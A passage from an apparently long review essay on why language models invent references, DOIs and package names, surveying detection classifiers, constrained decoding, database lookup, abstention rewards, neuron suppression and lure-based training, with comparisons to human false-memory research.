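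This kind of ranking is only a proposal, but Naser's classifier comes close to it. It uses 27 features of a reference's text, such as the number of authors, title length and how recent the year is, without consulting a database. Its AUC was 0.88, and it averaged 0.83 on models left out of its training, ranging from 0.67 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini. False references tended to have more recent years, which fits a drift towards typical values. But they also had fewer authors, which makes them less typical, so the classifier seems to have learned what models' errors look like rather than how typical a reference is.

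The classifier's scores also need caution. Most of the references that Naser labelled hallucinated were probably real papers with wrong details, so the classifier is better described as detecting faulty references than nonexistent ones. It may also have partly learned to tell copied references from recalled ones, if the real references in its training data included those that models had copied from a list in the prompt.

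Judging references by how plausible they look can be less accurate than guessing. Xu and colleagues asked their 13 models to classify 50 valid and 50 invalid references, one at a time, with web search switched on where the service allowed it. On average, the models accepted 30% of the valid references and 54% of the invalid ones, a discrimination score (d′) of about −0.6. Only one model was right more than half the time, and it rejected nearly everything. The prompt told the models to be rigorous fact-checkers, an instruction about as general as the warnings that did little to reduce false memories in people.

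A score below zero suggests that something systematically misled the models. The researchers drew the test from references they had verified by hand, most of which CiteVerifier had flagged. If the valid references came from that group, they were real works that were hard to find or oddly cited. The invalid ones had looked convincing enough to get past authors and reviewers. A model that judged references by how typical they looked would then accept the invalid ones.

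### Asking for supporting detail

People can check a memory by looking for details that a real experience would have left. This seems to have helped people who solved anagrams during study, but it often didn't work for Roediger and McDermott's students.

People can check a memory by judging how rich its detail is. The closest equivalent for a language model is the test by Agrawal and colleagues, who repeatedly asked a model who wrote a paper and measured only whether the lists of authors agreed, ignoring how convincing each list looked. A single list would be of little use, because a model can name authors for an invented paper as fluently as for a real one.

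The detail must be something the model cannot guess from the title. If a model credits every invented paper on a subject to the same famous researcher, its answers will agree and the paper will pass. Fabricated references tend to name prolific authors, so asking for the full list of authors or the first page should work better than asking for the best-known author. Similarly, one could test a package name by asking who first published it, or a court decision by asking for its docket number. Agrawal and colleagues tested only the question about authors, using computer science titles and models that are now old. The other questions are untested.

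Models often get arbitrary details wrong even for real papers, as the low accuracy of author lists indicates. Their answers may therefore vary for a little-known real paper, and the check would then flag it as a fabrication. Only a lookup could show that the paper exists.

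## Preventing fabrication by training, decoding and lookup

A model fabricates an identifier when it produces a false candidate and then fails to withhold it. Developers can block the first step by limiting what the model can write, or make the second less likely by training it to abstain. They can also avoid relying on the model's recall by having it pick a record from a database and having ordinary software copy the details.

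### Restricting the output to real names

*PackMonitor* describes a program that stops a model from naming a nonexistent Python package in an installation command. It acts while the model is writing.

1. A parser follows the text and does nothing during prose or ordinary code. When the model writes `pip install` in a block of code, the restriction switches on until the end of the line.
2. The program consults a map of 706,618 package names from PyPI, which records, character by character, how every real name can continue. (Computer scientists call such a map a deterministic finite automaton.)
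3. A token often contains several characters, so the program follows each token's characters through the map. If they reach a dead end, it sets the token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero.
4. The software picks the next token from those that remain. The model can end a name with a space or a line break only if the characters so far spell a complete name on the list.

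The researchers tested five small models on automatically generated programming requests. For comparison, they tried putting real package names in the prompt and asking the model to check its own answer. The table gives the percentage of recommended packages that did not exist.

| Model | No remedy | Real names in the prompt | Self-check | PackMonitor | Running time with PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
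| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 8.4% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 0% | 1.13 times |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 6.3% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 0% | 1.24 times |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.07 times |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 0% | 1.28 times |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.7% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 0% | 1.08 times |

The zeros follow from the design, because the researchers judged the names against the same list that the program enforces. The program adds little time. It takes about four seconds to build the map, but it does this only once and then loads the map in less than a tenth of a second. The paper reports 0.05 to 0.3 extra seconds per answer, although its figures for CodeLlama show an increase of 0.58 seconds.

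Retraining is less reliable and can do more damage. Spracklen and colleagues trained two of these models further on code without false package names. On their test, this cut the rate of false packages from 16.1% to 2.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 26.3% to 10.3% for CodeLlama. But the share of a standard set of programming problems that DeepSeek-Coder solved fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor left these scores unchanged, which is unsurprising because solving the problems involves writing a function and rarely requires an installation command.

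### When a real name is the wrong one

The researchers did not measure whether the packages suited the task, and the restriction can lead a model to choose an unsuitable one. They give the example of a request to install Protocol Buffers, a Google tool for storing data. Models may suggest `google-protobuf`, which resembles the import path `google.protobuf`, but the Python package is called `protobuf`.

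Suppose a model starts the name with `google-` 60% of the time and with `protobuf` 40% of the time. After `google-`, it picks the false ending 90% of the time and the ending of a real package, such as `google-auth`, 10% of the time. PackMonitor blocks the false ending, but the model can't undo `google-`, so it names a real but wrong package 60% of the time. If the software instead let the model finish each name, discarded the false ones and tried again, the model would name `protobuf` 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10), or 87%, of the time.

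Some systems reduce this problem with beam search, which follows several partial names at once and compares them. *GRAFT* (2026) describes a search tool for scientific papers that keeps 50 candidates and restricts each to a list of valid identifiers. Several papers can share one identifier, so a valid identifier does not always pick out a single paper.

A real but unsuitable package can also do more harm than an invented one, because it installs normally, whereas an invented name usually makes the installation fail, which alerts the programmer. The list may include harmful packages registered under names that models tend to invent.

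For identifiers with arbitrary slots, the restriction helps less. Suppose a program limits a model to registered DOIs, and 100 of the 1,000 possible endings after a certain prefix are in use. A model that had not memorized the ending would get it right once in 100 attempts instead of once in 1,000. But all its wrong answers would lead to real papers. Without the restriction, about 90% of its wrong answers would lead nowhere, and a simple check would catch those. The restriction would block almost no invented court citations, since most of them already point to real decisions.

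Package registries suit the method because they publish complete lists, although a program using an old copy will block new packages. Nobody has a complete list of web pages. The program also has to search the list quickly at every token, and *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) reports that simple versions of the method are too slow for large recommendation systems on specialised chips.

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *To Know is to Construct*, based one system of this kind on Jean Piaget's psychological theory of schemas. Their agent files notes on past conversations under keywords and can write only existing keywords when it looks something up. They call the set of keywords a schema, but it works in the opposite way to a schema in false-memory research, which supplies typical items whether or not they were present.

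When Zheng and colleagues replaced the restriction with a step that matched whatever the model wrote to the most similar real keywords, the agent's score on questions that draw on several conversations fell from 28.5 to 17.2. This suggests that the restriction helps the agent find more useful notes, but it does not show how much harm false keywords cause, because neither version used any. The comparison with human memory adds nothing to PackMonitor, which needs only a list of valid names.

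### Letting software write the identifier

Many research tools avoid the problem by never having the model write a full reference. The librarian aarontay (2025) describes one such design in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Each passage in a database has a short code, and a search returns relevant passages with their codes. The model writes its answer and puts a code after each claim. Ordinary software then checks that each code belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the stored reference. The model only has to copy a code from its context, and a wrong copy fails the check. The model can still attach a real reference to a claim that the source does not support.

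This design needs a limited, curated collection because the open web contains false references. aarontay describes a nonexistent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When asked to find this paper, the free version of ChatGPT treated it as real because a web page cited it.

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, tested how much it matters whether a model or a program writes the final bibliography entry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". In the first version, it could only search the web. In the second, it searched DBLP, a computer science index, and wrote the entry itself. In the third, it passed the index's key for the paper to a program, which fetched the entry and saved it to a file without showing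 it to the model. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Result | Web search only | Index search, model writes the entry | Index search, software writes the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

Access to the index eliminated wrong details even when the model wrote the entry, but the model often left out the DOI, volume or pages. Letting software write the entry also fixed the omissions, but didn't help with choosing the right paper, since vague descriptions often fit more than one. All 104 papers came from the index, so the method would find fewer papers in ordinary use.

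When the model used web search, some of its errors replaced unusual details with more typical ones. It changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad", for example, and Szeider describes such changes as corrections of unfamiliar names to common variants. Bartlett's readers made a similar change when they recalled canoes as boats.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a fix that leaves the model more control. Their three models wrote references using web search, and a program called clibib then looked up each paper in publishers' records. Each model received its own entry and the official one, and was told to replace its details with the official ones if both entries described the same paper. The share of wrong or missing fields fell from 16.4% to 8.5%, and the share of references with at least one error fell from 49.1% to 21.7%. Only 0.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong.

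In another version, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call clibib while they were searching. They improved less than in the two-step version, and 4.8% of their correct fields became wrong. The researchers conclude that it is better to separate searching from revising. They may be right, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the models that called clibib themselves first had to find the paper's DOI or web address. In the two-step version, according to the published algorithm, the program took it from the benchmark's own record of the paper. This difference could explain why GPT-5 corrected 57% of the details it had taken from other works in the two-step version, but 15% when it called clibib itself. The improvement will probably be smaller for users who don't already have the right DOI or address.

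The largest gains were in issue numbers (22.1 percentage points), DOIs (14.9) and page numbers (13.0). These fields are mostly arbitrary, so a schema is little help in filling them, and the pattern fits the comparison with human memory. But the remedy comes from database practice, and someone could have proposed it knowing only that models get numbers wrong.

### Rewarding abstention

When a model has neither a memory of an identifier nor a record to copy, the only honest response is to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests score models, so that developers stop rewarding guesses. Each question would include a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75 the penalty is three points, although the paper gives it as two.

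Other researchers had penalized wrong answers, but mostly without telling the model the penalty. If the instructions state the confidence threshold t, a single model can do well at every setting by abstaining more as t rises. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether the change would work, but they also want the rule in the main tests of coding and reasoning, because developers focus less on separate hallucination tests.

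Training that rewards abstention has had encouraging results in experiments. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before such training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about people, places and works, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The relative fall in accuracy was less than 15%, because the model mainly declined questions it would have got wrong. For example, if it had previously answered 30 of 100 PopQA questions correctly and 70 wrongly, it would now answer about 26 correctly and 19 wrongly, and decline the other 55.

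*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

Training can also teach a model to abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" under fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A common training method samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that early in training a model gives seven wrong answers and abstains once. The average reward is −0.875, so abstaining scores 0.875 above average and becomes more likely. Once the model abstains all eight times, every response has the same score and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if it could have found the right answer later.

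*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining of roughly 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated chance of answering the given question correctly. At p = 0.8, answering earns 0.8 on average and abstaining earns 0.2. At p = 0.1, answering earns 0.1 on average and abstaining earns 0.9. The method also reduces the reward if the model starts to abstain too often. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents the risk of collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Its remedy is similar to an existing method in which the model states its confidence and is scored on both its answer and how well that confidence matches the outcome.

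These experiments used factual questions, mathematics and search tasks, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to identifiers. For an obscure DOI, nearly every sampled answer would be wrong, and the model should learn to abstain. But it might also abstain on DOIs it knows or could look up, so the training material needs to include those as well as obscure ones. Rewarding a model for each field it leaves blank would encourage it to invent a paper and omit only the volume and pages, as GPT-4.1 once did for Niimi, so the score should depend first on whether the paper exists.

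Abstention training is the remedy with the closest counterpart in memory research. In the 1990s, Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith found that people who could withhold answers, and lost money for wrong ones, answered fewer questions but were right more often. However, Kalai and colleagues took the idea for abstention training from school examinations.

### Suppressing individual neurons

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce errors by changing neuron activity in Qwen2.5-32B. They measured how much each of the model's 1.77 million neurons contributed while it processed correct and incorrect references. For each field, they searched for neurons whose activity predicted errors, repeated the search on 20 random halves of the data, and kept the neurons found in more than 60% of the searches. The number kept ranged from 30 for DOIs to 224 for titles.

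The researchers then had the model write new references with these neurons switched off. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In a separate test, they quadrupled the activity of the selected neurons. The table gives the percentage of correct entries in the field that each set of neurons was supposed to affect.

| Field | No change | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons four times as active |
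|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for titles and 6.2 for authors, but lowered it for years and venues. Each condition had at most 100 references, so the gains amount to about six references each and could easily be chance. The researchers' test compared the selected neurons with random ones across the five fields and gave p = 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. That comparison also favors the selected neurons, because switching off random neurons damaged the model.

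Other results also suggest that much of the change is noise. Making the DOI neurons four times as active raised author accuracy to 23.7%, as did switching off the author neurons. The large drops in the last column are more convincing, but the researchers did not make random neurons more active for comparison, and strong interference with any neurons might disrupt a model's output.

Switching off neurons cannot add knowledge, so if the gain on titles holds up, the model must already have stored the right titles and failed to use them, as in the errors that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions. The comparison with false memory suggests this interpretation, but it did not guide the search for the neurons.

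### Training on real and false pairs

If models accept false identifiers because they resemble real ones, the comparison suggests that developers could train them on matched pairs of real identifiers and lures. No published experiment seems to have done this with DOIs, URLs or court citations, but several have done something similar.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) treats false package names as a failure to separate valid names from plausible invalid ones. In its example, Llama 3.1 8B recommended the real packages `cffi` and `iris` along with `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`, which do not exist in Python (`ecmwfr` is a package for the R programming language). The method edits the model's weights to make it distinguish valid names from invalid ones more clearly.

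*HII-DPO* (2026) trains models that describe images by using lures, which are images built because they tend to make a model mention objects that are not there. The model is trained to prefer accurate sentences to sentences that name a missing object. Brewer and Treyens's office without books would be a comparable lure for a person.

Both *HII-DPO* and *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) use direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It gives the model a preferred and a rejected answer and increases this margin relative to the original model:

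margin = log P(preferred answer) − log P(rejected answer)

The choice of pairs affects what the model learns. If the preferred answer is a real DOI and the rejected one differs only in the last digit, the probabilities of everything before that digit cancel. Training then acts only on that digit, so the model learns one DOI and little about when to abstain.

*The Reasoning Trap* uses a more suitable design for training models to use software tools. When the right tool is available, the preferred response uses it, and when the tool is missing, the preferred response says so. A version for identifiers would pair a request about a real paper with one about an invented paper of the same kind. The model would learn to prefer the correct DOI to "I don't know" for the real paper, and "I don't know" to a made-up DOI for the invented one.

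Bang and colleagues can generate a practically unlimited supply of lures by recombining real names into false ones. The real items must be ones the model has already learned, or the training will reward it for guessing DOIs. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new facts reduced hallucination at first but later increased it.

Training might also make false names seem familiar. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how well models separate real things from invented ones of the same type, such as a real mineral from an invented one. The score is the average probability a model gives to "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones. Training models on documents that presented a false fact as true lowered this score from 0.938 to 0.620. The probabilities for real things hardly changed, so the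 drop came mainly from higher probabilities for invented ones. Lure training presents false items as wrong, which should help, but researchers should check whether it still makes those items seem familiar, because repetition increased false recognition among the hurried participants in Benjamin's experiment.

A fair test would use real and false DOIs from journals left out of the training. The table shows two hypothetical outcomes for a model that accepts 80% of real DOIs and 60% of false ones before training.

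| | Real DOIs accepted | Lures accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| After training, outcome A | 50% | 27% | 0.61 |
| After training, outcome B | 78% | 25% | 1.45 |

In outcome A, the model has only become stricter, and a reward for abstaining could have achieved the same. Outcome B would support lure training, because the model distinguishes real DOIs from false ones much better than before. The improvement should be limited to DOIs that left some trace in its weights.

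Outcome B alone would not show that the comparison with human memory had helped. To test that, researchers would need to train a second copy of the model on the same real DOIs paired with random false strings, then test both copies on the same new lures. If the copy trained on lures did clearly better, the resemblance between false and real items would matter for training, as it does in experiments on people. If both did equally well, any false examples would work, and developers would not need research on human memory to choose them.
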